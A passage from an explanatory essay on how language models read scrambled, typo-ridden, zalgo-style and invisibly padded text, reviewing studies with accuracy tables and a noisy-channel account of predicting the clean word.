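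That mismatch has two possible explanations. One is that restoring a scrambled sentence is an unusual request, and a model may fail because it doesn't follow the instruction, which is why the Tokyo team added the ordinary question task. The other is that the questions are easier, because a model could use surface statistics to answer them. In one example, the evidence contains "oJn amRh" and the options are four golfers, one of them Jon Rahm. A model could pick him by matching a few letters, without working out the rest of the sentence. The recovery task has no clean options to match against, so GPT-4's 95.9% on recovery is stronger evidence of reading than its 87.8% on the questions.

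Even full scrambling leaves some clues. Spaces, punctuation and word order survive, and each capital moves with its letter, so the capitals in "oJn" and "ermtnoTuna" (Tournament) show which letter comes first. Knowing the first letter helps. In a separate comparison, *Unnatural Error Correction* kept two letters of each word in place and varied which two. Models generally did worst when both positions were random, better when one was the last letter, better still when one was the first, and best with the first and last together. However, the letters of "tournament" can go in 907,200 different orders, so GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have included "ermtnoTuna". A short word like "the" has only five wrong orders, and the web probably contains all of them.

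The team also tried two older datasets. On DREAM, which asks about longer dialogues, GPT-4's lead over the other models grew, and scrambling tended to lower accuracy most on questions involving arithmetic, even for GPT-4. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five options each, models saw worked examples and reasoned in writing before answering. Scrambling every word of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%. In one published transcript, GPT-4 writes out the unscrambled question before solving it.

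GPT-4's internals aren't public, so the Tokyo team used the open Llama 2 models to study why some models read scrambled text better than others. They trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to DREAM questions from Llama 2's hidden states. For Llama-2-70b, the classifiers' accuracy changed from layer to layer in a similar way with fully scrambled dialogue and with random letters, which fits the model's poor results. They also gave the much smaller Llama-2-13b extra training on Simple English Wikipedia, with 30% of the longer words scrambled in 60% of the samples. Afterwards it had a positive recovery rate on fully scrambled sentences and beat Falcon-180b, which is about fourteen times its size. The same training on unscrambled text mostly made little difference. A model can therefore fail on scrambled text because it hasn't been trained enough on it, and a larger model's success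 may not be due to its size.

### Single words and harder tasks

The words around a scrambled word, even half-legible ones, narrow down what it could be. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) removed this context in *Tokenization Falling Short* by asking models to unscramble single words, such as "nad" for "and". GPT-4 Turbo did best, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters beat the 8-billion version. Both Llama models had trouble with words of 12 to 18 letters.

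That is a little surprising, because few long words share all their letters with another word, so a model that could look up words by their letters should identify long ones easily. The model may have trouble working out which letters are there, since a long scrambled word arrives as many unfamiliar tokens and the model has to recover the spelling of each. Chai and colleagues also tested spelling directly by asking for, say, the fourth letter of an ordinary word. Llama 3 70B was right 1% of the time with no examples in the prompt and 55% of the time with three. Three examples can't have taught it how English words are spelled, so much of the failure without examples must have come from how the model handled the task.

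The type of question also matters. *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT families on five datasets, using more than 20 ways of reordering, inserting and deleting characters, words and sentences. Accuracy typically dropped slightly, and the models used more tokens and time. The effect was larger on mathematics and other tasks with several logical steps, which fits the Tokyo team's result on arithmetic. A plausible reason is that one misread word in a maths problem can change the answer, while a reader can miss several words of a dialogue and still get the gist.

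In some of these tests, GPT-4 did better on scrambled text than on clean text, by 0.2 to 2.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Yu and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models' human-like abilities are statistical and driven by data. But a gain this small could be chance, and it doesn't favour any of the three explanations, since all of them involve learning from data. BoolQ is also a weak test of reading because its questions are about facts from Wikipedia, many of which a model may have learned in training, so it could score well on scrambled text without reading it. The news quiz, with its random-letter control, is a better test of reading.

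### Invisible characters

The closest controlled comparison to zalgo text comes from a study by Zhuo and colleagues, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems with whole-number answers. The problems aren't multiple choice, so a guess is rarely right. The instruction before each problem was not garbled.

Zhuo and colleagues inserted one, two or three *variation selectors* after every visible character, including spaces. These are invisible Unicode characters that normally set the form of the preceding character, such as the colour or black-and-white version of a symbol. The researchers chose them at random from the full set of 256. The text looks normal on screen, so a person can read it easily.

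Variation selectors resemble zalgo marks in the ways most relevant to tokenization. Both are nonspacing marks in Unicode that attach to the preceding character, and both block the merges that would build a word when they sit between its letters. Three selectors per letter still add fewer bytes than typical zalgo. At three or four bytes each, they bring "doctor" to about 77 bytes, compared with 126 for ten zalgo marks per letter. But most selectors are probably much rarer in training text than combining accents, which many languages use, so a model has had less chance to learn what they do.

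The same study included two other kinds of garbling for comparison. The shuffled version puts the letters of each affected word in random order. The typo version makes one deletion, one replacement, one swap and one insertion in each affected word, which can turn "world" into "w0adl". Both leave numerals and words of one or two letters unchanged. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. "Thinking" means the model wrote a long chain of reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the same model with and without this reasoning.

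| Model | Clean | 1 selector | 2 selectors | 3 selectors | All words shuffled | Typos in all words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 | 90.4 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 | 82.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 | 58.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 | 71.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 53.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 62.2 | 5.5 |
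| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 38.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 40.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 35.8 | 6.9 |

These models score within three points of one another on clean problems. When three invisible characters follow each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solves most of the problems, but Qwen3-30B solves almost none. So models that are about equally good at the underlying task can differ widely in how well they read text full of invisible characters.

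Size explains part of the difference. Among the Qwen3 models without thinking, accuracy on fully shuffled text rises with every step up in size, from 0.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 71.6% for the largest. With invisible characters, larger models don't always do better. With one selector, the 14-billion-parameter model scores 11.7%, below the 8-billion (18.8%) and 4-billion (15.1%) models. The model family matters too. Llama-3.1-70B, at 10.0%, does worse than a Qwen model a small fraction of its size.

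How much written reasoning helps depends on the model and the amount of garbling. With three selectors, it more than doubles DeepSeek's accuracy, from 32.8% to 70.6%. It raises Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 14 points with one selector but doesn't improve it with three. Perhaps a long chain of reasoning can help a model repair partly legible text but not illegible text. That wouldn't explain why reasoning lowers Qwen3-235B's accuracy on fully shuffled text from 71.6% to 58.0%, while raising it from 76.0% to 88.2% when 70% of the words are shuffled.

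Typos in every word reduce accuracy far more than shuffling does. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to lost information: a shuffled word still has all its letters, while a word with four typos has lost some and gained others. None of the four operations alone did nearly as much damage as all four together, and deletion was the most harmful single operation. The typo results also serve as a control, because both versions keep the numerals and the shortest words. Qwen3-30B solves only 1.1% of the problems with typos, so its 40.7% on shuffled text must come largely from reading the shuffled words rather than guessing from the numbers.

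### What makes the noise harder to ignore

The invisible characters break words into single letters and also fill the text with irrelevant tokens. The irrelevant tokens seem to be the main problem, since Qwen3-30B loses less than three points when the experimenters only split clean problems into single characters.

Accuracy depends heavily on how varied the noise is. Zhuo and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller sets of selectors. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when they used the same selector everywhere, but fewer than 3% when they drew from all 256, even though the number of extra characters was the same. (The comparison appears to be at three selectors per character, the only level at which the full set brought accuracy that low.) With a single repeated selector, the model has only one pattern to ignore and sees hundreds of examples of it within the problem itself. A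 zalgo generator that uses a handful of different marks may therefore produce much more legible text than one that picks from all 112, even if the two outputs look equally messy.

Visible noise was worse than invisible noise. When the experimenters inserted the letter "A" instead of a selector, one "A" after each character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%. Two did less damage than one, because the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the letter next to it. When the experimenters forced every character into its own token, two no longer did less damage. A model can learn to ignore noise in separate tokens, but it first has to take apart a token that combines a real letter with a false one. Zalgo marks mostly stay out of the letters' tokens, so they should be less harmful than an inserted "A".

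Longer texts were harder to read when they contained invisible characters. Zhuo and colleagues put a story before each problem and varied its length. On clean text, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was still 93.2% with the longest story. With one invisible selector after each character, accuracy fell from 43.4% without a story to 37.0%, 28.9% and 5.2% as the story got longer. A zalgo test on one short sentence, such as Nouri's with GPT-4o, may therefore overstate how well a model would handle a page.

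Typos and partial shuffling showed no such effect. With 30% of the words shuffled, accuracy rose from 71.6% without a story to about 77% with one. But when all the words were shuffled, adding even the shortest story dropped accuracy from 40.7% to about 1%. Zhuo and colleagues describe the model as robust to longer shuffled text, which doesn't fit this result. The drop is also suspiciously steep, since the same model with the same story solved 56.9% of the problems when 70% of the words were shuffled. Someone should repeat this measurement before drawing conclusions from it.

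### Does the model write out a clean copy first?

GPT-4 unscrambled an algebra problem in writing before solving it. If models always did this, their success might depend largely on the written copy. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the responses Qwen3-30B gave with thinking mode off by whether the model wrote out a correct clean version of the problem, wrote out a faulty one, or went straight to the solution. They used the same model to sort the responses, so the counts are approximate.

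With one selector per character, the model wrote out the problem 67.3% of the time, but only a third of those copies were right:

| What the model wrote | Share of responses | Correct answers within the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct clean copy | 22.4% | 93% |
| A faulty copy | 44.9% | 28% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% |

Overall, responses that included a copy of the problem were right 49.6% of the time, against 33% for those without. That alone doesn't show that copying helps, because a model is more likely to both copy and answer a problem correctly when it can read it well. Responses with a faulty copy seem to do no better than responses without one.

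Changing the prompt gives better evidence. In one version, the experimenters told the model that the text contained meaningless invisible characters and that it should remove them first. In another, they included one worked example in which the response began with a clean copy. Accuracy rose with both prompts for Qwen3-30B, and mainly with the second for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Model and prompt | 1 selector | 2 selectors | 3 selectors |
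| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary prompt | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, told to remove the noise | 66.0% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, one worked example | 78.8% | 20.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary prompt | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, told to remove the noise | 16.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, one worked example | 50.8% | 3.3% | 1.0% |

Both models wrote out the problem more often with the new prompts, and almost every time with the worked example. The copying may not account for all of the extra accuracy, since the prompts also showed that there was noise and how to handle it. Still, Llama's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.8%, so its score with the ordinary prompt was a poor measure of what it could read. A low score on garbled text is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it seems until someone has tried a few prompts.

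With shuffled words, Qwen3-30B wrote out the problem more than 99% of the time without being asked, so the experimenters also tested forbidding it. With 30% of the words shuffled, accuracy was 76.0% when the prompt required a copy and 68.8% when it forbade one. With 70% shuffled, the figures were 51.8% and 43.1%. With every word shuffled, they were 34.5% and 35.0%, both below the 40.7% from the ordinary prompt. Requiring a copy rather than forbidding one therefore raised accuracy by about eight points when the text was partly legible. If the model obeyed the ban, it could do most of its reading without a copy.

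Qwen3-30B copied a noisy "the" as one token, and it continued to write whole words or large parts of words even when the worked example showed a clean copy split into single characters. Zhuo and colleagues had hypothesized that a model would spot the pattern, skip each noise character, copy each real one, and then solve the clean problem, as a careful person might. A model following that procedure would have written "the" as three tokens, t/h/e. The researchers conclude that the model recovers the word by an implicit process before it writes anything.

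That seems right for the written text. To give the single token "the" a high probability, the network must already have combined three separate letters internally and discounted what lay between them. Some attention heads could still skip the noise, and the researchers did find heads that attend mainly to the real characters. But the accuracy figures are evidence against an exact rule, such as "ignore every variation selector". Such a rule would work as well with three selectors as with one, with 256 kinds as with one, and on long texts as on short ones. Qwen3-30B's accuracy gets worse in all three cases.

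This kind of internal process could involve a shared representation, but the copying experiment doesn't show that it does. The model might produce "the" from the fragments without entering the state it uses when it reads a clean "the".

### From invisible characters to zalgo text

Variation selectors are only a stand-in for zalgo marks, so estimates based on them could be too high or too low. Real zalgo often has ten or more marks per letter, and accuracy in Zhuo and colleagues' tests was still falling at three. But a model's training data probably contains far more combining accents than variation selectors, and it may include zalgo itself, which is a common joke online. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so models available in October 2026 may score higher.

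Nouri's trial with GPT-4o did use zalgo, but it was informal, and the marks may have given away the topic. OpenAI may also have stripped the marks before the model received the message, which is a possibility in any test of a finished product. Nouri's count of about 1,300 tokens doesn't rule this out, because it came from OpenAI's online tokenizer, not from the conversation with GPT-4o.

The same doubt applies to the best results in Zhuo and colleagues' study. They ran the smaller models themselves but used the companies' online services for DeepSeek and Qwen3-235B, which were too large to run. The four rows for these models are also the four highest for invisible characters. Accent stripping would also delete variation selectors, which belong to the same Unicode class as the accents.

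The scores make it very unlikely that a service deleted every selector before the text reached the model. If one had, the model would have received the same clean problem each time, and accuracy would have stayed near 94%. Instead, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell by six to nine points with each additional selector. Partial cleaning is harder to exclude, but for instance, a filter that removed only the 16 most common selectors would leave about 94% of the noise. This objection doesn't apply to shuffled words, because no standard normalization step puts letters back in order.

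Cleaning zalgo text doesn't always make it easier to read. A common form of Unicode normalization merges a letter with a mark wherever a ready-made accented letter exists. It would turn an "e" under ten marks into an "é" under nine, so the model would no longer receive a plain "e".

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by running an open model locally and checking which tokens it receives. With a commercial service, the experimenter can check the number of input tokens billed. If a zalgo sentence is billed for as few tokens as its clean version, the marks probably didn't reach the model. The Tokyo team's control would also work well here. The experimenter would put the same marks on random letters and measure how often the model still gives the right answer. Varying the number of marks from zero to thirty would then show whether accuracy declines gradually, as it did with the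 selectors, or stays flat, which would suggest that a filter is removing the marks.

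## Could garbled text in the training data explain the ability?

Language models train on huge amounts of text that nobody proofread, so recall probably explains much of their ability to read common typos. It is a weaker explanation for their ability to read fully scrambled words, and token sequences that the training data can't have contained.

### How much garbled text do models see?

Mistakes are easy to find in the kinds of text that models train on. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (Hagiwara and Mita, 2019) collected more than 350,000 corrections of misspellings and grammatical errors, in over 15 languages, from the code-sharing site GitHub. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) drew over 40,000 typos from Wikipedia's edit history. Edit histories pair each mistake with its correction, so a model trained on them would have seen direct examples of how to repair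 spelling.

Scanned books and newspapers add errors of another kind. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) lists 110 frequent misspellings, many of which look like scanning errors, such as "Engiand" for "England", "bope" for "hope", and "houfe" for "house". "Houfe" probably comes from the long "s" of old print.

Those figures are collection sizes and don't measure how often errors occur in web text. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023) measured a milder kind of variation. It examined about 543 million pairs of words with distinct British and American spellings in C4, a web collection that Google used to train its T5 model. In 10.8% of the pairs, or about 59 million, one word had the British spelling and the other the American. Both spellings are accepted, so these are not errors. Published rates for typos, scanning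 errors, scrambled-word memes or zalgo in web-scale training data are hard to find, so any estimate of a model's exposure is partly guesswork. But even if people misspelled only one word in 10,000, a trillion words of training text would contain 100 million misspellings.

### Where exact recall runs out

A word has only a few likely typos. Swapping two neighbouring letters of "kitchen" gives six forms and leaving out one letter gives seven, and a large training set could easily contain all thirteen. Scrambling gives far more forms, because the seven distinct letters of "kitchen" can go in 7! = 5,040 orders, all but one of them wrong. If the first and last letters stay in place, as in typoglycemia, only 119 wrong orders remain.

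Suppose the training text contained scrambled copies of "kitchen", each in a random wrong order. With $N = 5{,}039$ wrong orders, the number of copies a model would need to see, on average, is

$$N\ln 2 \approx 3{,}500 \ \text{ for half of the orders}, \qquad N(\ln N + 0.58) \approx 46{,}000 \ \text{ for all of them.}$$

That is for one word of moderate length. Zalgo allows far more variants. If each letter of "doctor" gets ten marks drawn from the 112 common ones, there are $112^{60}$ possible versions, or about $10^{123}$.

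GPT-4 restored fully scrambled sentences almost perfectly, and it can't have done so by relying on having seen each scrambled word before. Having seen close variants may not explain it either, because a scramble of "kitchen" like "tnehkic" may share no tokens longer than a letter or two with any other scramble of the word.

The defender can instead say that the model learned a general skill, that it learned from many garbled words how to recover a word from jumbled pieces and now applies this to jumbles it has never seen. People who say "it's all in the training data" may mean either this or recall, which are different claims. Learning the skill takes enough examples of the right sort, but they need not include the particular garbled form. The skill could work through a shared representation or through surface statistics.

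### Training with and without noise

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used artificial languages to test whether noise in the training data can teach a model to read garbled text. They wrote grammars that produce strings of a few hundred symbols from an alphabet of three. The rules are nested, much as an English sentence divides into phrases and phrases into words, but with seven levels. They then trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on these strings. The grammars allow so many strings that a test string would almost never match a training string, so the models could not rely on recalling whole strings.

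The test used the first 50 symbols of a valid string, each with a 15% chance of being swapped for a random one. Fewer than 1% of these beginnings stay unchanged. The model had to finish the string so that its ending fitted the original beginning.

| Noise in the training strings | Correct endings after a damaged beginning |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 30% |
| Single symbols replaced at random | about 79% |
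| Small groups of symbols replaced at random | about 82% |
| Small groups replaced in one fixed way | about 60% |

Damaging a tenth of the training strings was enough to get the benefit. The third row is the most relevant to garbled text because that model trained on a different kind of damage from the one in the test, yet did as well as the model trained on the same kind. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of errors. The fixed replacements helped less, perhaps because they were less varied, but Allen-Zhu and Li also applied them at a lower rate.

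Damage in the text could still affect what the noise-trained models wrote. Their high scores came at low temperature, which makes a model nearly always pick its most probable next token. When the researchers sampled from the full range of predictions instead, the models continued damaged beginnings with further errors and mostly continued clean ones correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch". It fits the behaviour of the base models in Zheng and colleagues' study, which answered broken-up questions in broken-up English.

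A recent experiment found much more robustness in a model trained only on clean data. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP blocks on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers and tested whether the models could predict the next one. Their ten-layer model, trained only on clean sequences, was still right half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted. After further training on sequences with half the positions corrupted, it could handle 90% corruption with the same accuracy, and its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. After training with 90% corruption, however, the model solved only 60% of the clean sequences.

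The two studies differ in how much spare information the input holds. In a sequence with a constant step, any two undamaged neighbours reveal the rule, and a test sequence has 40 to 140 numbers. A model that learns from clean data to combine evidence from many positions therefore gains some robustness without training on damaged data. Ordinary English also has spare information, which helps a reader guess a damaged word from the words around it. But a number sequence contains nothing like spelling, so we can't tell from Garg and Beck's small models whether clean text would teach a model to rebuild "kitchen" from its letters.

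For real language, the evidence comes from studies that added noise to training text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports a 2018 finding by Heigold and colleagues that training on noisy text reduces the harm from noise. Garg and Beck gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct extra training on corrupted text, which generally made it more robust. Some of the clearer gains were on words whose inner letters were shuffled. The Tokyo team's Llama 2 experiment, described earlier, also suggests that such training helps, and few of the longer scrambled words in its test can have matched any in the extra training.

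### Token sequences that training can't have contained

We can rarely be sure that a model never saw a particular typo or scrambled word in training. Non-canonical tokenization largely removes that doubt. As Zheng and colleagues explain, a BPE tokenizer always produces the same tokens for the same text, and its tokens do not cross the spaces between words. If it makes "doctor" a single token, the sequence do/ctor never stands for that word in the training data, however large the data is. One exception is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers deliberately split some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training.

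Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, including school science questions, trivia and mathematics. In one condition, they picked a tokenization at random from those finer than the normal one. In the other, they split the text into single characters. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
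| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The often-quoted figures of 93.4% and 90.8% belong to the best of the three models. They are also somewhat inflated, because they include lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that usually have four options, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its score, but only about 14% of its lead over blind guessing. Qwen fell from 86.4% to 83.8% on the same questions and kept about 96% of its lead. OLMo did better where it had to write out an answer, solving 38.1% of the problems on GSM8K, compared with 73.9% normally. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer answers help because the model soon has its own normally tokenized words to work from.

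On a few tasks, the unfamiliar tokenization worked better than the familiar one. Splitting text into characters raised Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at picking the right description of a piece of code. If the model could read only forms it had seen in training, the unfamiliar tokenization should never have done better. The researchers chose these tasks because they expected finer tokens to help, so the gains don't show how the model would perform in ordinary use, but they are still evidence against the idea that it only recalls forms from training.

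Zhuo and colleagues ran a similar test on GSM8K with models of many sizes:

| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The smallest Qwen model loses more than half its score, and the largest loses under three points. Larger models generally memorize more, but that wouldn't help here because there was nothing to memorize. If the Qwen3 models trained on broadly similar text, as models in one family tend to, the difference must come from how much each could learn from it. In their written answers, the models neither commented on the strange tokens nor tried to reconstruct the normal ones first.

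### Does the ability come from pretraining?

Llama-3.1-8B could already read single words in non-canonical tokens after pretraining. Zheng and colleagues asked its base and instruction-tuned versions to repeat words given in this form, and the base model was right 90.8% of the time and the tuned one 92.0%. So the babble that base models produce after broken-up questions doesn't necessarily mean that they can't read them.

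The researchers also varied the instruction tuning of a small Llama base model to see which part made its replies fluent. After ordinary tuning, 78.6% of the words in its replies to character-split questions were common English words. This fell to 7.0% when the tuning data ran each instruction and reply together with no formatting between them, and to 18.1% when it kept the formatting but replaced each instruction with the first part of a reply. The model apparently has to learn that a reply is a separate turn in a conversation and need not copy the question's style, which has more to do with writing replies than with reading garbled text.

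Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed the ability through training. Perfect symmetry would mean that a model does exactly the same thing with every tokenization of a string. To see how near OLMo-2-7B came to this, they took its hidden state at the end of a programming prompt and measured how far it moved when they changed only the tokenization:

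$$\mathbf{x}_\ell^{\mu} = \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\mu} - \mathbf{h}_\ell^{0}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell^{0}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ with normal tokens, and $\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\mu}$ is the one with alternative tokenization $\mu$. During pretraining, the average displacement shrank considerably in every layer examined except the last, but it never disappeared. Typos showed the same pattern. The training text contains typos but no alternative tokenizations, so we would expect this similarity if the model were learning one skill that handles both.

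However, this measurement depends on the scale of the hidden states. The average displacement grew at the model's last "layer", which only rescales the vector from the layer before it. Some of the shrinkage in earlier layers could therefore come from changes in the length of the hidden states.

Jain and colleagues also counted how often at least one of several alternative tokenizations of a prompt led to a working program. This rate rose slowly during pretraining and jumped with instruction tuning. They take this as a sign that post-training plays a dominant role. But the success rate with normal tokens rose at the same stages, so the model may simply have become better at programming. The word-repeating test also suggests that much of the reading ability comes earlier.

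### Strings that a search algorithm invented

The strings in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* are new in another way: nobody wrote them. The researchers start with a clean sentence $S$, shuffle its words and insert exclamation marks. A search program then changes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the models' gradients to shortlist promising replacements, and keeps the version that makes the models most likely to restore the original. Formally, it looks for the string

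$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t),$$

where $M$ ranges over two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Vicuna, and $t$ over prompts that ask for a restoration. The result is a mess of code fragments, foreign words and punctuation with bits of the original scattered through it.

The researchers then gave the strings, along with questions in plain English, to five models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-4o. One set of questions was about invented entities, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The other was simple maths problems.

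| How the information was given | Invented facts | Simple maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Strings from the search | 80% | 54% |

Strings that suited two models also worked fairly well on five others. Base models could use them too. Given eight worked examples in normal English, the Llama-3-8B base model solved 42% of the maths problems when they were garbled, compared with 87% when they were in clean text.

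The researchers attribute this to noise filtering followed by reordering. They removed tokens one by one and measured how far the final hidden state moved, to find out which tokens mattered. Removing a token that also occurred in the clean sentence usually moved it more than removing junk. They also found that the hidden states for the clean and unnatural versions grew more alike as the model read the question, and concluded that the question helps the model organize the keywords. Some of that convergence may occur simply because both inputs contain the same question.

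Exact recall can't explain these results, because the strings didn't exist before the search. But the results are limited evidence that models can read broken words, because many of the original words survive whole. Models performed much worse when the researchers excluded the original tokens from the search, so much of the success may come from picking out legible fragments. The search also selects for what models can already decode, so the strings are far from a representative sample of noise.

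### Are these inputs as new as they look?

The best argument for the training-data explanation is that ordinary text already gives models a good deal of practice with words split in different ways. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, list some splits of "signature". With a space in front, it is one token. Without the space but with a capital, it becomes Sign/ature, and in capitals SIGN/ATURE. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives an example of one word whose variants use 19 different tokens, before counting capitals and leading spaces. Zheng and colleagues describe a proposal that such variants push models to learn spelling as a general way of connecting them. For instance, GPT-2 receives "dictionary" as one token but "dictionaries" as diction/aries, and the shared spelling links the two.

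Models learn a lot about the letters in their tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) asked models to spell out single tokens after seeing a few examples. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% exactly right and Amber-6.7B 58.86%, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because each model was tested on tokens from its own vocabulary. Exposure plays a part in this knowledge. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a separate program to recover spellings from token embeddings, and it recovered more from tokens that are common in text.

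A result from Zheng and colleagues supports this reply rather strongly. They showed the two Llama models a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into non-canonical tokens, and asked which one had the mistake. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The models had trouble telling an oddly split word from a typo. That makes sense, because typos are a common reason for familiar words to be split into unexpected tokens in training, so the models were trained on similar cases even if the exact token sequence is new.

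This reply weakens the claim that models cope with something wholly unfamiliar, but it no longer explains the ability as recall of particular forms. On this account, models learn a skill from typos, capitals, plurals and spelled-out words, and apply it to sequences that no training text contains. It is less clear how much of the skill depends on garbled text. One could find out by training two language models on the same large corpus, with the misspellings corrected in one copy, and testing both on typos, scrambles and non-canonical tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the model trained on the corrected copy would do worse. But it would probably still learn to read some broken words, because its text would contain both "signature" and "SIGNATURE".

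## Does predicting garbled text well require working out the clean text?

An ideal predictor would give every possible next token its exact probability given all the text so far. No real model does this, but lowering the training loss brings a model closer to it. What an ideal predictor would do after a garbled word is therefore relevant to real models, and the formula for its prediction includes the clean word.

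### What an ideal predictor computes

Let $g$ be the garbled form, $c$ the text before it, and $w$ a clean word that the writer may have meant. The writer meant one of the candidates, so the rules of probability give

$$p(\text{next}\mid g,c)=\sum_w p(\text{next}\mid w,g,c)\;p(w\mid g,c).$$

In words: for each candidate, find how probable the next token would be if the writer had meant that word, then average the results, weighting each by the probability that the candidate is right. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

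$$p(w\mid g,c)\;\propto\; p(g\mid w,c)\;p(w\mid c).$$

The factor $p(w\mid c)$, called the prior, is the probability of the word in that position before anyone looks at its letters. The factor $p(g\mid w,c)$ is the probability that someone who meant $w$ would write $g$. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls it the channel model, because engineers picture the clean word passing through a noisy channel that distorts it. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM built spelling correctors on this formula around 1990.

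Suppose a text reads "Please send me the order morf", and the writer scrambled the letters of the last word at random. "Form" and "from" have the same letters, so the writer could have meant "order form" or the start of "order from last week". Suppose also that the prior is 0.06 for "form" and 0.02 for "from" (both numbers are invented). Four different letters have 23 wrong orders, so the channel factor is 1/23 for both words and cancels out. The weights are therefore 75% for "form" and 25% for "from".

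Now suppose that "by" follows "form" 8% of the time and "from" 0.1% of the time, while "last" follows "form" 0.1% of the time and "from" 10% of the time. The ideal predictions are

$$p(\text{by})=0.75\times0.08+0.25\times0.001\approx0.060, \qquad p(\text{last})=0.75\times0.001+0.25\times0.10\approx0.026.$$

A program that replaced "morf" with its best guess, "form", and discarded the alternative would give "last" a probability of only 0.001. If the text continued with "last week", that program's loss at "last" would be 6.9, compared with 3.7 for the ideal predictor. Ideal prediction therefore differs slightly from correcting the spelling, because the ideal predictor keeps both candidates. Once "last" arrives, its weight on "from" rises from 25% to 97%.

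The balance shifts with the context and the kind of error:

| Text so far | Prior for form / from | Channel for form / from | Weight on "form" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Please send me the order morf | 0.06 / 0.02 | 1/23 / 1/23 | 75% |
| Please send me the order fomr | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.001 / 0.00001 | 99.7% |
| I took the train form | 0.000001 / 0.1 | 0.99 / 0.001 | 1% |

In the second row, the writer makes ordinary typing slips. "Fomr" is one swap of neighbouring letters away from "form" and two away from "from", so the channel is enough to identify "form" as the intended word. In the third row, the writer typed a correctly spelled word, but an ideal predictor would still treat it as a slip.

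Jurafsky and Martin use real counts to work out the intended word behind the misspelling "acress" in the phrase "versatile acress whose". If the prior is only each word's frequency, "across" narrowly beats "actress". Counts of word pairs reverse this, because "whose" follows "actress" with a probability of 0.0010 and "across" with a probability of 0.000006. A language model reads from left to right, so it has to predict "whose" before seeing it. If "actress" and "across" are the only candidates, the published figures at that point give them probabilities of about 93% and 7%. The formula then gives "whose" a probability of about 0.0009. A predictor that took the word to be "across" would have a much higher loss at that position, by about 5 nats.

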